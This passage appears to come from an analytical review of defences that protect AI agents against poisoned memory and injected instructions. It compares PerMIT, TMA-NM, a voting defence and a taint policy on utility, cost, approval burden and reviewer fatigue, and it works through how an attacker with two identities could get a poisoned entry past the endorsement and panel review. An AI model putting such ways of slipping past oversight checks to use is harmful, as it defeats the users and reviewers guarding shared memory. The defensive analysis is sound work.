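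The ideal reviewer always makes the right decision, which in these tasks is always to approve, because they contain no attacks. A gate that approved every request without checking it got exactly the same utility scores. The range of 86 to 96 therefore shows how useful PerMIT is when every request is approved. It does not measure whether the same reviewer would stop an attack.

Models acting as reviewers rejected some harmless requests. The rate was 9 to 14% when the agent's own model was the reviewer and 8 to 32% with the two small Qwen models. In the worst case, Qwen-3.5-4B rejected 37 of Kimi-K2.5's 115 harmless requests, and the harmonic mean fell from 90 to 50. The larger Qwen model was not consistently better than the smaller one, so a developer would have to test a reviewer with the agent it will serve.

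These scores are not directly comparable with those of Das and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues say they averaged over seven types of task, but seven scores in steps of five can't produce an average such as 92.5, while six can. The missing type is probably recall after a million tokens, because Qwen-3.6-27B scored 94 with a context of only 32,768 tokens and sliding-window memory, a design that scored zero in the original benchmark because it forgot such distant facts. The omission doesn't affect comparisons within the table if every row leaves out the same type.

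### What TMA-NM's 100% leaves out

Louck reports that TMA-NM, the defence based on independent trusted sources, kept 100% of legitimate utility for actions that two such sources had already confirmed. When a legitimate action relied on outside information without that confirmation, TMA-NM always asked the user to approve it instead of carrying it out automatically.

Asking for approval is sensible when an email supplies a new account number, but it means the agent can act alone only as often as trusted sources can confirm such details. If two trusted sources back 60% of the payments that rely on outside information, TMA-NM will make those payments alone and stop for approval on the other 40%. Louck has not measured this share in real use. A company may have both a supplier register and a bank service that confirms account details, while a person who gets a plumber's invoice by email probably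 has neither.

Utility fell from 96% to 77% without the confirmation route, so about a fifth of the legitimate tasks in that test depended on outside information that trusted sources had confirmed. The share could be quite different elsewhere, because Louck wrote the scenarios.

Stricter settings interrupt the user more often. Louck recommends at least three sources for large payments and changes to permissions. A payment that two sources confirm would go through under the default rule, but would need the user's approval under the stricter one.

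### Ten model calls or a microsecond

With no defence, answering a question takes one model call. Sharma's voting defence takes ten, because the model answers once from each of five samples of memory and a judge labels each answer. Running the samples in parallel limits the delay to about twice the normal response time, but doesn't reduce the cost of the ten calls.

Sharma puts the cost at roughly $0.001 per question with Claude Haiku 4.5, which looks too low. The main round of tests cost about $2 for about 3,160 calls, or about $0.006 for a question that takes ten calls. At that rate, a company whose 1,000 employees each asked 20 questions a day would pay about $127 a day, compared with $13 at one call per question. This is affordable for short questions about company policy, but a tenfold increase would be harder to afford for an agent that reads long documents with an expensive model.

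A tighter bound requires more computing. Using 11 samples lowers the bound for one false entry in a pool of 20 from 10.4% to 3.4%, provided an answer needs more than half of the votes. Each question then takes 22 calls.

Rules about origin take far less computing to enforce, since the monitor only compares labels. Louck measured 1.3 microseconds for each TMA-NM decision, against about two seconds for a language model to judge whether an entry looks malicious. That figure can't include contacting a bank or a supplier register for confirmation, which would take much longer. Checking the tag on a signed entry takes less than a microsecond, according to Sharma.

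PerMIT falls somewhere in between. It checks labels with ordinary code but uses a language model to search the untrusted memory, in several rounds if necessary. Using another model as the reviewer adds roughly one call per task. Jiang and colleagues counted between 98 and 125 review requests for every 120 harmless tasks.

### A day of email under two designs

Suppose someone gives their assistant six jobs in one day, some involving earlier emails. The table shows what would happen under the taint policy, if it worked as designed, and under PerMIT with the user as reviewer.

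| Job | Taint policy | Approvals under PerMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise this morning's email | Done | None |
| Reply "see you at 4pm" to an invitation | Blocked | One, for the sender's address |
| Write to a new client who has emailed, quoting the hourly rate the user mentioned last month | Blocked | Two, for the client's address and the agent's wording |
| Send a sister the dentist's phone number, which arrived by email last week | Blocked | One, for the number |
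| Send a brother the same number | Blocked | None |
| Say when the user's passport expires, which they mentioned in spring | Done | None |

The taint policy never prompts the user, but the user has to send four messages manually. PerMIT completes all six jobs and prompts the user for four approvals. It doesn't prompt for the sister's and brother's addresses, because the user typed them, or for the phone number a second time, because the first approval still holds for the email tool.

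TMA-NM would probably require the user's approval twice, once for each of the two addresses that came from emails, unless trusted sources such as a company directory and a customer database confirmed them. It checks the values that matter for security, such as the recipient, and would probably not check the phone number or the wording. But each approval covers a single action, so another email to the same client could prompt another request. PerMIT's reusable approvals save the user this work but carry a greater risk of misuse.

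### How much work can users share?

PerMIT can also reduce approvals by letting users rely on each other's. In a simulation with 120 users and 122 shared entries, Jiang and colleagues found that sharing saved each user 2.36 approvals, or 38%, which implies a drop from about six to about four.

Requiring more endorsements before an entry becomes available to everyone added little work. Raising the requirement from 3 endorsements to 14 added 0.64 approvals per user and lowered the proven upper bound on a poisoned entry's chance of acceptance from 61% to 1%. These bounds assume that ordinary reviewers catch poison 40% of the time and that a panel that settles disputes catches it 60% of the time.

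The saving applies to knowledge that many people need, such as how to fix a common fault. It wouldn't help with most of the day's email above, since nobody else needs to approve that client's address or the dentist's number.

In the live test, agents in communities solved telecom support problems and reviewed each other's notes. As the communities grew from 24 agents to 90, reviews per agent stayed at about 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell slightly for the other two models, while the number of approved notes grew at least fourfold.

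The filter may have made the agents somewhat less useful, however. With 90 agents and no attack, new agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average completion score of 0.88 when they received every shared note and 0.80 when they received only the approved ones. The difference was in the same direction but smaller on the other two models. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

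### When the reviewer stops reading

A user who gets four approval requests a day will get 1,000 over 250 working days. If one of them contains an attacker's address, a user who approves everything without reading will be right 99.9% of the time. Reading takes time, and the user will rarely see a reason to do it more carefully, so habituation is likely, meaning that people respond less and less to a prompt they see often.

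How far it would go with memory approvals is unknown. Jiang and colleagues used language models and simulated reviewers, and they acknowledge that measuring human effort needs a separate study. Louck counted the actions that would need confirmation but did not study how people respond to confirmation requests.

At most 10% of attacks got past the PerMIT gate that approves everything, but those attacks were not designed to exploit an inattentive reviewer. What Jiang and colleagues proved in Lean about a single user's memory would still hold if that user approved an attacker's address without reading it.

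In shared memory, the bound itself depends on attention. In the setting Jiang and colleagues use as an example, a poisoned entry needs ten endorsements, and the attacker controls two identities. The entry can succeed in two ways. All eight honest reviewers may miss it, or one may reject it and the dispute panel may then clear it. The panel has 31 seats and needs 20 votes to clear an entry. The attacker holds one seat, so at least 19 of the 30 honest members must make a mistake. If every honest reviewer catches poison with probability q, the ceiling on the chance of success is

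(1 − q)⁸ + Pr[at least 19 of 30 honest panel members miss it].

With q at 60%, this gives the 0.9% mentioned earlier. If tired reviewers caught only 50%, the ceiling would rise to 10.4%, and at 40% it would be about 45%. Asking for more endorsements would hardly help, because nearly all of the risk comes from the panel. At a catch rate of 50%, going from 10 endorsements to 20 would lower the ceiling only from 10.4% to 10.0%, and users would have more requests to review.
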